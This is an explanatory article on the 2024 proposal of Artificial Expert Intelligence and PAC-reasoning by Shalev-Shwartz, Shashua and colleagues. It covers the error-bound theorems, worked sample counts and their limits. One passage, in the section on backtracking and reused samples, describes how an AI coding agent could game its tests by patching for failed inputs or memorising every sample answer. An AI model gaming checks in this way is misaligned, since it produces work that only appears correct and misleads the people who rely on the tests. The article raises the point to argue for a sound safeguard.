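# Artificial Expert Intelligence and PAC-Reasoning: the 2024 Proposal by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and Colleagues

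## What is Artificial Expert Intelligence, and why aim for it instead of AGI?

Artificial Expert Intelligence (AEI) is a proposed goal for AI research, which is to build a system that solves new problems in one field with the precision of a top human expert. Its proponents offer it as an alternative to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the older goal of a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues introduced AEI in *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, a purely theoretical paper they posted to the preprint server arXiv on 3 December 2024. They also proposed PAC-reasoning, a method for limiting errors in a long solution by testing each step on samples while the system is still working on the problem.

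The nine wrote it at AA-I Technologies, now doubleAI, a startup that Shashua founded in Jerusalem in August 2023, according to the Israeli business daily Globes (*Amnon Shashua's AA-I unveils new approach to AI*, 2024). Amnon Shashua is co-founder and chief executive of the driver-assistance company Mobileye and a professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His Mobileye profile, *Prof. Amnon Shashua*, dates the startup's founding to 2024 instead. Shai Shalev-Shwartz is Mobileye's chief technology officer, also a Hebrew University professor, and co-author of a widely used textbook on machine learning theory (Mobileye, *Prof. Shai Shalev-Shwartz*). That background explains much of the proposal's form. The contribution notes credit the formal analysis to these two alone. They credit several of the others for software, although the paper reports no experiment. Globes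 wrote at the time that the company was already trying the approach on algorithmic problems.

### What the term covers

The short definition of artificial expert intelligence is domain expertise combined with the kind of critical, precise reasoning that top human experts have. In the fuller definition, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require an artificial expert to know its field, combine that knowledge inventively when it faces a new problem, tell correct statements from incorrect ones, and admit when it does not know.

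The abilities to tell true from false and to admit ignorance matter most here. The language models of 2024 had been trained on more text about most fields than any person could read, and they recombined it easily, but they produced falsehoods as fluently as truths and seldom declined questions that were beyond them. Narrow AI, which the authors also want to move beyond, can excel at one task, as a chess program does, but is useless on problems its builders did not foresee. The model for AEI is the working scientist. Shashua had at first wanted to build a "superscientist" in software, as Globes reported in *Shashua's artificial expert intelligence co AA-I raises funds* (2025).

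The paper's epigraph is a question from the Talmud about which scholar is preferable, "Sinai", who knows many subjects, or the "uprooter of mountains", whose sharpness in one subject is exceptional. AEI is plainly on the side of the uprooter. (The Talmud's own answer, in the tractate Horayot, is Sinai, on the ground that everybody depends on whoever has the wheat.)

Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues promise a "concrete, constructive definition" of AEI but fall short of providing one. Their only numbered definition is of a computation graph, a way of writing a solution as a network of smaller functions that pass their outputs to one another. They set no test, score or threshold that would let an outsider tell whether a system has reached AEI. Read charitably, "constructive" could mean that the definition is the recipe, so a system counts as an artificial expert if it reasons in the way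 the theorems describe. But then the goal and the method are the same thing, and it becomes hard to ask whether the method reaches the goal. To judge whether a system had reached AEI in organic chemistry, for example, readers would have to decide for themselves which chemists to compare it with, on which problems, and how often it may be wrong.

### The case against generality

The argument starts from a survey of what people have meant by intelligence. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its written conversation could pass for a person's. The authors take later definitions from Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which gathers about seventy. Marvin Minsky defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, Roger Schank as getting better over time, and Ray Kurzweil as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to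 achieve goals. None of these includes breadth, but other definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection do. Five of the eighteen by AI researchers explicitly require a range of environments, tasks or knowledge, and the definition Legg and Hutter distil from the collection is about achieving goals "in a wide range of environments".

Most of the argument relies on the definition of intelligence in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which separates intelligence from skill. Builders can give a system as much skill at a given task as they like by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data, and a hand-built chess program mainly shows the intelligence of its engineers. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, after accounting for what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalize from that experience.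 Other things being equal, a system that learns to play a game decently after ten tries is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, even if the slower learner ends up stronger.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues adopt this view of intelligence as acquiring skill, and add that a system should acquire skill when it meets a new problem, not only during earlier training. They find that the reasoning models of late 2024 fall short of this standard. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released as a preview weeks before the proposal, spend extra computation on hard questions and try out lines of reasoning before answering. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues class this as search, in which the model explores using abilities already fixed by training and does not become more reliable at any single step by working on the problem.

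Searching and learning are probably less distinct than this suggests. PAC-reasoning doesn't require changing a model's weights either. It adds evidence by running candidates on sampled inputs and discarding those that fail, which gives a bound on the error of the survivors. This is learning in the statistical sense the authors have in mind. But a model that writes a function, tests it and rewrites it after a failure does something similar, though less systematically and with no stated error bound, and coding agents built on general models now do this routinely. So the complaint seems fair against a model that only deliberates, but much weaker against one that can check its work.

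The authors therefore conclude that generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence. A system can cover every subject and still learn nothing while it works on a problem, so generality is not sufficient. It is not necessary because efficient learning within one field already satisfies the definition and because, they add, great achievements come from specialists. Coverage of the launch, such as CTech's *Amnon Shashua's new AI venture aims to push the limits of machine learning*, also emphasized that intelligence need not be general to be useful.

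The appeal to specialists is the weakest part of this argument. Every human specialist also has general intelligence, so the historical record cannot show that generality contributed nothing to their work. A molecular biologist, for example, reads papers written in ordinary language, borrows methods from statistics, and judges whether an odd reading comes from the cell or the instrument. Chollet makes the related point that high skill at a demanding task is good evidence of general ability in a person, because people have no other way to acquire that skill.

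Machines can match experts at some tasks without the broad abilities of humans, which partly supports the authors' argument. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had earned two of its makers a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry two months before the paper came out, and it is clearly not general. But AlphaFold is narrow AI, and AEI is supposed to overcome narrow AI's lack of adaptability. The argument needs an example of a system that handles unforeseen problems in its field as an expert does, but without the broad abilities that human experts bring to them, and the authors don't offer one.

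One can still make the more modest claim that generality may be the wrong goal, even if it is useful and perhaps indispensable as an ingredient. A laboratory that needs correct answers in one field gains little from a system that is fairly good at everything else. Shashua does not seem to doubt that AGI is possible. According to Globes, he told a conference in September 2024 that there were signs of a broad intelligence "somewhere just around the corner". He objects instead to AGI as a target. The company, doubleAI, later spoke of surpassing experts where expertise is rarest and most valuable, which fits that practical objection better than a thesis about the nature of intelligence.

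Chollet's definition doesn't clearly favour the specialist either. It measures efficiency over "a scope of tasks", and the formula allows that scope to be a single field, which is in effect what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues choose. But Chollet himself sees intelligence as a matter of broad abilities, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind his benchmarks, uses the same definition to define AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

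ARC Prize's side of the debate has also attached a measurement to the idea. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system meets environments it has never seen, and its score depends on how many moves it needs to solve them. It beats the benchmark if its efficiency, averaged over a private set, is at least human level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Still, people can debate whether that test is the right one, which they can't do for AEI because its paper proposes no comparable measurement.

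### Three kinds of reasoner

In this proposal, an expert differs from a fluent generalist in its control over precision, not its breadth. Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues sort reasoners into three types by how they handle error in a single step. A logical reasoner takes only steps that follow with certainty, as in a formal proof. An intuitive reasoner takes steps that are usually right, and its error rate per step stays the same once it is in use. A scientific reasoner also begins with guesses, but it tests them, and it can make the error of each step as low as the problem requires by running more tests.

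A program that plans delivery routes, for example, needs a function that finds the shortest path between two addresses. The logical reasoner would prove the function correct. The intuitive reasoner would write it from experience and move on. The scientific reasoner would write several versions, test them on many street maps where it can check the answer, and keep one that never failed. A proof is the better guarantee when it is feasible, but much of science and engineering has no axioms to start from. Even a good intuitive reasoner becomes unreliable on long problems, because small errors compound from step to step.

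Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues relate this to a distinction in psychology that they credit to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, between System 1 thinking, which is fast and instinctive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and reflective. They add a System 3, a form of reasoning modeled on the scientific method that gets its precision from empirical tests.

The systems do not correspond one to one with the reasoners. A language model that writes out a long chain of thought is reflective, so it belongs under System 2, but it is still an intuitive reasoner if the error rate at each step is unchanged. Reflection may catch some of the errors, but it does not provide an estimate of how many it missed. System 3 seems to add little to psychology, since careful people have always checked their guesses and Kahneman would presumably have counted the checking as System 2. But it is a clear enough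 name for the engineering requirement that a system be able to set its own error rate and run the tests needed to achieve it.

### PAC learning

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) gave a precise account of what a machine can learn from its surroundings in a reasonable number of steps, without explicit programming. Valiant later won the Turing Award for the PAC model that grew out of this work. Shalev-Shwartz's textbook with Shai Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), explains the model using papayas as an example.

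A learner wants a rule that predicts from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. Different kinds of papaya occur in proportions the learner does not know, called the distribution. The learner tastes some papayas, called the samples, each drawn independently at random from this distribution. It also has a fixed list of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class, and the simplest version of the theory assumes that some rule on the list is perfect. The learner picks any rule from the list that correctly predicts the taste of every sample.

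The learner can trust that rule on the next papaya only within limits, and Shalev-Shwartz gives two reasons in the lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning*. First, some kinds of papaya may be too rare to appear in the sample. If a kind makes up one papaya in a thousand, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and the learner then has no idea how it tastes. The learner therefore can't guarantee a perfect rule, only one that errs on at most some share ε (epsilon) of papayas. Second, the whole sample may be unrepresentative by chance, with the same sort of fruit over and over, so even this guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the chance that the sample misleads. The "approximately" in PAC refers to ε and the "probably" to δ.

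The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Consider one bad rule, wrong on more than a share ε of papayas. It agrees with a single random papaya with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent ones with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the list holds |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule on it survives all m tests is below |H| × e^(−εm). To keep that chance no larger than δ, it is enough to take

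m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. With ε and δ both at 1 percent, a list of a thousand rules needs 1,152 samples, a million rules need 1,843, and a billion need 2,533. Each thousandfold increase adds about 691 samples. Shalev-Shwartz gives the example of a finite class made up of all the functions that Python programs up to a certain length can compute. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10^400 strings of 200 characters, and about 92,600 samples would be enough to choose among the programs they contain at the same ε and δ.

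The formula gives the number of samples needed, but not the computation needed to find a rule that fits them, and no computer can check 10^400 programs one by one. As programs get longer, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to their length, while the time needed to search through all of them grows exponentially. Removing the limit on which rules are allowed doesn't solve this, because by the "no free lunch" theorem, a learner with no such limit will do no better than a coin toss for some distributions. In ordinary machine learning, the system learns its rule before anyone uses it. PAC-reasoning applies the same calculation during use, to candidate steps in the problem at hand, and depends on short lists of candidates to keep the search feasible.

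Combining PAC learning with reasoning is an older idea than the paper might suggest. *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) traces a line of work from Roni Khardon and Dan Roth's "learning to reason" in 1997 to Juba's 2013 method for answering logical queries directly from data. In between, in 2000, Valiant proposed a semantics for logic that tolerates a small share of exceptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite Valiant's 1984 article but none of these later works. The later works mostly concern whether a logical statement holds in nearly all cases, and they do not build a solution out of tested parts.

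## How does PAC-reasoning keep errors from piling up?

A long solution can fail even when each of its steps is nearly always right. If each of k steps is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the whole solution succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, or about e^(−kε) when ε is small. At an error rate of 1 percent per step, a solution with 20 steps succeeds 82 percent of the time, one with 100 steps 37 percent, and one with 500 steps less than 1 percent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that an intuitive reasoner can't go far beyond what it learned in training, because complex new problems need long solutions and its error rate per step never improves.

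The formula is older than their paper, and people dispute how well it fits language models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used it in 2023 to argue that a model's answer becomes less likely to be correct as it gets longer. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the answer is right only if every step is, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states explicitly. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that a model's errors aren't independent if it can look back over its own output.

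That dependence can help, since an agent can recover from a mistake, or hurt, since a mistake left in its record can cause later ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore call the formula "only a baseline" in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using a language model to annotate them. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A routine check after each step could presumably have caught some of these errors.

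Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's error rate stays constant during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord withdrew his earlier suggestion that it does, because a new analysis of data from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had convinced him that the rate falls. But in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) showed that such data can't settle the question, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant error rate, can produce the same overall decline. When Zhao asked two open models for twice as many steps, their accuracy fell even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

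Whatever the exact curve, small gains in accuracy per step can matter a great deal on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps at which a chain's chance of success falls to a given level. The chance drops below half at 69 steps with 99 percent accuracy per step, at 693 steps with 99.9 percent, and at 6,932 steps with 99.99 percent. PAC-reasoning aims for such gains by testing every step, and it sets a stricter standard for each step the longer the chain may get.

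### Bottom-up reasoning

In bottom-up reasoning, the system writes each function before any other function uses it. The solution is a computation graph in which each vertex is a function and each arrow carries one function's output to another. The arrows never form a loop, so the functions can run in order from 1 to k. The first function takes the problem's input, x. Each later function takes the outputs of some earlier ones, and the last function's output is the answer.

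The delivery-route program could take a street map and a list of addresses as input. One function might locate the addresses on the map, another might find the shortest path between each pair of stops, and a third might choose the order of the stops.

The actor adds functions to the graph one at a time. At each step, it uses the unfinished graph and any text the system has gathered to produce a finite list of proposals, called the proposal class. Each proposal consists of a function, the earlier outputs it will use, and an example validator, a procedure that checks whether the function's output on a given input is correct. The validator therefore defines what the function is supposed to do.

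Validators replace the labels used in ordinary PAC learning. PAC-reasoning doesn't require anyone to know the right final answer for any sample, whereas the papaya learner finds out how each sampled papaya tastes. How to build a validator depends on the field. In an experimental science, experiments can provide the correct output. Many algorithmic problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest brute-force calculation, or testing on small cases and assuming that larger ones behave similarly.

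To test a proposed function, the critic draws m random samples of the original problem's input, runs the existing graph on each, and feeds the results to the function. This tests the function on the kind of inputs it will receive in use, including any oddities that earlier functions introduce. The critic keeps the function only if the validator accepts its output on all m samples.

The surviving proposals become branches of a search tree, so the system can go back and try another if one fails. Once the actor treats the graph as complete, it calls the decomposition oracle, which checks whether the functions would together solve the original problem, assuming each does its own job correctly. If customers have asked for delivery at certain hours and no function accounts for this, the oracle should reject the graph even if every function works perfectly.

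If the search fails, the system answers "I don't know", as the authors think an expert would. They give no rule for when to stop searching, and their theorems don't limit how often the system may give this answer. The guarantee applies only to solutions the system returns, so a system that always gave up would never violate it.

### How many samples a step needs

Because the critic sees only a sample, a faulty proposal could pass by luck. Lemma 1 gives a number of samples that makes this unlikely. If the actor offers |P| proposals and the critic uses

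m ≥ ln(|P|/δ) / ε

independent samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving proposal is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs.

The proof is the same as the papaya calculation, except that a validator's verdict replaces the known taste. A proposal with an error rate above ε passes all m tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and summing this bound over |P| proposals gives at most δ.

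The proposals can take different inputs and return different kinds of output, since the proof depends only on whether each one passes or fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also note that the critic looks for a set of good functions, while a PAC learner looks for one. That difference seems minor, because the classical proof already covers every rule that fits the sample. More importantly, Lemma 1 doesn't assume that any proposal is correct. If all of them are bad, the critic will probably discard them all, and the search must backtrack or stop.

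### From one step to the whole solution

Theorem 1 extends the guarantee to a graph of up to k_max functions, a limit that the user sets in advance. It reserves half of the total error tolerance ε for the decomposition oracle and divides the other half equally among the functions. Each function may then be wrong on at most ε/(2k_max) of inputs. The theorem also divides the failure probability, so each step gets δ/k_max. Putting both values into Lemma 1 gives

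m ≥ ln(|P| · k_max/δ) · 2k_max/ε.

With this many samples, if the search ends with a graph within the size limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ the graph is correct on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

The proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. The graph can be wrong on an input only if the decomposition fails there or one of the functions does. The functions together add at most k_max × ε/(2k_max), or ε/2, to the probability of error, and the oracle adds at most another ε/2. The same kind of sum limits the chance of a misleading sample at one or more steps to δ.

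This sum bounds the total error whether or not the functions' errors are independent. If several functions fail on the same difficult inputs, the total error is smaller than the sum. The theorem therefore avoids much of the dispute over how errors accumulate in language models. The critic tests each function in its place in the chain, so there is no need to predict a long chain's error rate from the usual accuracy of the model that wrote it.

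Suppose a user wants to be 95 percent confident (δ = 0.05) that a program is wrong on at most 10 percent of inputs (ε = 0.1). The actor offers ten proposals at each step, and the graph may have up to 20 functions. Each function may then err on at most 0.25 percent of inputs, and the critic needs 3,318 samples. A proposal with an error rate of exactly 0.25 percent would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing all 3,318 tests. With an error rate of 1 percent, its chance would be about three in a quadrillion.

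The critic will also reject many functions that are good enough. A function that errs on 0.1 percent of inputs is well within the tolerance, but it has only about a 4 percent chance of passing 3,318 tests. For an even chance of passing, a function can err on only about one input in 4,800. The actor therefore has to produce a nearly perfect function at every step, or the system will probably end by returning "I don't know."

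### Top-down reasoning

Some programs fit badly into a fixed graph. The paper's example is a version of merge sort that merges single items into sorted pairs, pairs into sorted groups of four, and so on until the whole list is in order. The main function, merge_sort, chooses which groups to merge, and a helper function, merge, combines two sorted groups into one.

In a computation graph, every call to merge needs its own vertex, and the number of calls depends on the length of the list. Sorting eight items takes seven merges, and sorting 1,000 takes 999, so a graph for 1,000 items would have 1,000 vertices, including one to receive the list. The system would have to write merge again for each call, and the critic would need 244,122 samples at the same settings as before. The graph would sort only lists of 1,000 items.

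In top-down reasoning, the system writes merge_sort first and then merge, once each. Throughout the search, it keeps one set of functions it has implemented and another of functions it has named but not implemented. At the start, the unimplemented set contains only the main function. The actor proposes ways to implement a function from that set, and its proposals may call for new helpers. The search ends when the unimplemented set is empty.

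In the paper's text, the new helpers go into the implemented set, but this must be a mistake for the unimplemented set. Otherwise the search would end as soon as the system had written merge_sort, even though it had not yet written merge.

The critic has to test merge_sort before merge exists, so the actor supplies a reference implementation of each helper, which must be correct but may be slow. A reference version of merge could pool the items of both groups and repeatedly pick out the smallest one left. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider language models fairly good at writing such brute-force code. The critic runs merge_sort with the reference version, and a validator checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

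When the system later writes the real merge, the critic gets realistic test inputs by running the program on sampled lists and logging every input that merge receives. Random pairs of lists would be misleading, because merge only has to work on sorted lists, and even a correct version would fail on others. Logging inputs this way works only if the system writes each helper after the code that calls it.

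One list of eight items produces seven logged calls to merge, which are not independent because they come from the same list. Lemma 2 therefore treats all the calls from one sample as a single test, which merge passes only if it handles every call correctly. The proof of Lemma 1 then applies, and the required number of samples is again ln(|P|/δ)/ε.

Theorem 2 gives the requirement for a whole program with up to k_max functions:

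m ≥ ln(|P| · k_max/δ) · k_max/ε.

Top-down reasoning needs half as many samples as Theorem 1 requires, because it has no decomposition oracle and the functions can use the entire error tolerance. The critic tests the main function on the original problem with correct helpers, so a bad decomposition shows up as a wrong answer. However, the system needs reference implementations and a validator for the whole problem. With up to 20 functions, each may now err on 0.5 percent of inputs, and the critic needs 1,659 samples. Merge sort has only two functions, so 120 samples would be enough for lists of any mix of lengths.

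The merge_sort code printed in the paper contains a bug that this testing would very likely catch. The main loop stops too early when the length of the list is one more than a power of two. The code returns the list 2, 1 unchanged, and it turns 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. On randomly ordered lists with lengths chosen uniformly from 1 to 1,000, it would be wrong about 0.9 percent of the time. A programmer who tried a few such lists would probably miss the bug. With 1,659 samples, the critic's chance of missing it would be about one in two million.

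### What the testing costs

The number of samples grows slightly faster than the permitted chain length. The table uses the same ε, δ and number of proposals per step as before.

| Maximum number of steps | Success without testing, at 1% error per step | Samples, bottom-up | Samples, top-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 3,318 | 1,659 |
| 40 | 67% | 7,190 | 3,595 |
| 100 | 37% | 19,807 | 9,904 |
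| 500 | 0.7% | 115,130 | 57,565 |

Going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the number of samples by about 2.17. Halving each step's error tolerance doubles the number, and the logarithm adds another 8 percent. By comparison, suppose an intuitive reasoner makes an error on 1 percent of steps, can recognize a correct final answer, and starts again after every failure. It would need about 150 attempts on average for a chain of 500 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. PAC-reasoning avoids this exponential growth as long as the actor keeps offering proposals that can pass.

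The total amount of testing grows faster than the number of samples per step. In the bottom-up example, the critic tests ten proposals on 3,318 samples at each step, which takes 663,600 validator checks over 20 steps, even if the search never backtracks. A 40-step chain takes 2,876,000 checks, more than four times as many, so the work grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. That is far slower than exponential growth, but it could still be expensive if each check requires a laboratory experiment.

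Testing only the finished program would take far fewer samples, if a validator for the whole problem exists, but testing each step makes the search manageable. Choosing among ten proposals at each of 20 steps gives 10^20 possible programs. By the formula in Lemma 1, 491 samples would be enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every program that errs on more than 10 percent of inputs. But the system might have to run an enormous number of programs before it found a good one. If the critic removes bad proposals at each step and the search never has to go back, the system tests only 200 proposals.

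Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to reduce the computation needed for long chains. They had a small language model solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and it completed the puzzle without an error. If a model is right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total computation grows in proportion to s × ln(s).

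Voting can take this little compute because it relies on the right answer being the most common one. If the model usually makes the same mistake at some step, more votes will only confirm it, whereas a validator can catch it. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy for the puzzle, so it did not have to work out how to break the puzzle into steps. Their system has to vote on every move of each new puzzle, while PAC-reasoning produces a program that can run on new inputs without further tests.

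## What do the guarantees depend on?

Both theorems assume that the system can recognize a correct step. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this is a challenge in "highly diverse or poorly understood domains", and they leave it to future research to find ways for a system to build its own validators and decomposition oracles. They also accept that a search may end in "I don't know". They don't discuss several other problems that appear in the wording of the theorems and in the proofs.

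### Validators and oracles

Each source of validators that the authors suggest has limits. Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find, but this can depend on what the user asks for. In the delivery-route program, a validator can easily check that a route visits every address, but nobody knows a fast general way to check that no shorter route exists. The validator would have to check something weaker, such as whether the route is no longer than a human dispatcher's.

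Testing on small cases is reliable only if large ones behave similarly. For years, the binary search in Java's standard library had a bug that appeared only in lists of about a billion items or more. When the validator is an experiment, testing ten proposals on 3,318 samples takes 33,180 experiments for a single step, and measurement error will make some verdicts wrong.

Theorem 1's guarantee depends mostly on the decomposition oracle. The oracle has to confirm that functions accepted by their validators would together solve the problem, so it has to detect validators that are too lenient. With ε = 0.1, it may be wrong on at most 5 percent of inputs, but the paper gives no method for building such an oracle or measuring its error. If the error is much higher than that, no amount of testing of the functions will make up for it.

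Theorem 2 has no oracle, so it provides no way to detect a lenient validator for a helper function. A language model may well write these validators. Suppose each independently has a 1 percent chance of being unsound, meaning that it accepts badly wrong outputs. The chance that all are sound is then 82 percent for 20 validators and less than 1 percent for 500. The compounding of errors that PAC-reasoning removed from the functions would recur in the validators. A model can also misread a problem the same way when writing a function and its validator. If it takes "shortest" to mean distance when the customer meant time, the two will agree on every sample, so the check will not reveal the error.

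Models were still poor at the related task of designing evaluations of AI systems in late 2026. METR asked them for new evaluations, and its staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is only weak evidence about validators, since designing an evaluation probably takes more judgment than writing a check for one function.

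*From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) doesn't explain how to make a reliable validator either. It assumes one is available and refers readers to the 2024 paper, which says the method depends on the domain. The 2025 paper adds that a system could learn the validator from examples, but a learned validator has its own error rate.

### Average error and single questions

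Even with perfect validators, the guarantee applies to the average error over a distribution of inputs. The faulty merge_sort code is wrong on about 0.9 percent of randomly ordered lists of 1 to 1,000 items, well within ε = 0.1. But a user whose lists all contain 513 items would get a wrong result about 99.8 percent of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this user, because the critic drew its samples from a different distribution.

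A sample can also miss rare inputs. A kind of input that makes up one case in 10,000 is missing from a sample of 3,318 about 72 percent of the time. The user can set a smaller ε, but the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion, so an ε of 0.0001 would take about 3.3 million per step. The average also counts every error equally, so a route that is a minute too long counts as much as one that sends a truck over a closed bridge.

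PAC-reasoning therefore suits algorithms that will run many times on inputs like those in the sample. The guarantee's meaning is less clear for a single question, such as whether a conjecture is true. If that question is the only possible input, every sample is the same, so one check by the validator answers it and the statistics add nothing. One could instead treat the conjecture as one of many similar ones, but a method that is right about 90 percent of them may still be wrong about this one.

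Testing a mathematical conjecture on random cases can show only that exceptions are rare. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers up to any limit above 1, at least half have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The claim first fails at 906,150,257. Mathematicians need a proof to rule out such exceptions, although PAC-reasoning could still help to write a program that searches for them.

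### Backtracking and reused samples

Lemma 1 applies to a list of proposals that the actor fixed before the critic drew the samples. In the proof of Theorem 1, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then add up the chances of failure only over the functions in the finished graph, at most 20 in the running example. A search that backtracks and reuses its samples breaks both conditions. The critic could have accepted a bad proposal in any of the many branches that the search later abandons. If the whole search uses the same samples, the proposals at one step also depend on which earlier proposals the critic accepted using those samples.

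Suppose the search explores a million nodes, each an unfinished graph for which the actor makes ten proposals. With 3,318 samples, the chance that a proposal over the error limit passes can be as high as 1 in 400 at each node, so this could happen at up to about 2,500 nodes. Most of these proposals would be only slightly over the limit. If ten million proposals with a 1 percent error rate were tested on fresh samples, the chance that any of them would pass is about 1 in 30 million.

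The proof is easy to repair. The critic draws fresh samples at every node, after the actor has made its proposals, and the maximum number of nodes, N, replaces k_max inside the logarithm:

m ≥ ln(|P| · N/δ) · 2k_max/ε.

The k_max outside the logarithm stays the same, because only functions in the finished graph can cause errors when the graph is used. With a million nodes, the number of samples required per node rises from 3,318 to about 7,646. If the search uses all its nodes, it needs about 7.6 billion samples in total, which is too many to collect in a laboratory, though a computer might be able to generate them.

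The whole search can also use a single sample if the actor never receives the test results and makes its random choices in advance. With ten proposals at each of 20 steps, there are about 10^20 possible proposals, and a sample of about 19,700 is enough to cover them all.

But an actor is more useful if it can see the test results. A coding agent that is told which inputs failed can patch its function for just those inputs. In the extreme case, a function that stores the right answers to all 3,318 samples would pass every test and could be wrong on every other input. Fresh samples are the simplest protection against this.

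### When the search finds nothing

The theorems do not guarantee that the search will find a solution, and requiring a function to make no errors on the samples makes failure more likely. Suppose the actor offered ten functions that each err on 0.1 percent of inputs, well within the 0.25 percent limit. If their errors were unrelated, the critic would still reject all ten about 69 percent of the time.

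The critic could allow more failures if it drew more samples. With 20,000 samples and up to 26 failures allowed, it would keep each of these functions about 92 percent of the time, instead of 4 percent, and still reject functions over the limit with the confidence that Theorem 1 requires. This takes about six times as many samples but could save a lot of searching.

The failure probability δ limits how often the system returns a bad program across all problems, including those on which it gives up. If the actor can solve only one problem in 100 and δ = 0.05, the system could return one good program and as many as five bad ones per 100 problems, on average, without violating its guarantee. Most of the programs the user received would then be bad. Lowering δ by a factor of 500, to 0.0001, raises the number of samples per step only from 3,318 to 5,804, and the system would then return a bad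 program on at most one problem in 10,000, on average.

### Testing the finished program

In top-down reasoning, the system has a validator for the original problem, so it can test the finished program directly. A program that is wrong on more than 10 percent of inputs passes 30 fresh checks less than 5 percent of the time. So 30 checks are enough to certify one finished program, while Theorem 2 requires 1,659 samples at every step for the same ε and δ.

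These checks also make the gap in the proof harmless. As long as the samples are new, it doesn't matter how the search reused its old ones or whether a helper's validator was too lenient. If the program fails, the system can go back to searching. With 100 fresh checks for each finished program, it could try 1,000 programs and keep the same overall confidence.

When someone can check the final answer, testing each step mainly helps the search. If a mistake in step 2 caused a test to fail only after step 20, the system would have wasted 18 steps of work, and the failed test wouldn't show which function to replace.

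Bottom-up reasoning needs these tests more because it may not have a validator for the whole problem. For example, engineers can test the parts of a new bridge, but they can't wait a century to see whether it stands. In such cases the guarantee depends heavily on the decomposition oracle, and the hardest thing to test is probably whether the oracle is right that correct parts will produce a correct whole.

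### Do errors really compound exponentially?

The case for PAC-reasoning also depends on the assumption that an ordinary reasoning model has a fixed error rate per step. Critics object that some steps matter much more than others, and that models can notice and correct their own mistakes.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* makes the point about unequal steps with a formula that has two error rates, one for a few key tokens and another, close to zero, for the rest. Tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1 percent error rate and the rest are without error, it is right 82 percent of the time. If every token had a 1 percent error rate, the answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts.

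That is a good reply to LeCun, who counted tokens, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count sub-problems, and every sub-problem may be a key step. Their formula also doesn't need steps to have equal error rates, because it depends almost entirely on the sum of those rates. A chain of 100 steps, each with a 1 percent error rate, succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 90 perfect steps and 10 with a 10 percent error rate succeeds 35 percent of the time. Unequal error rates help only if the number of hard steps grows more slowly than the problem. In puzzle experiments without outside tools, *LEAD* (2026) found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps, but accuracy still fell quickly as the solutions got longer.

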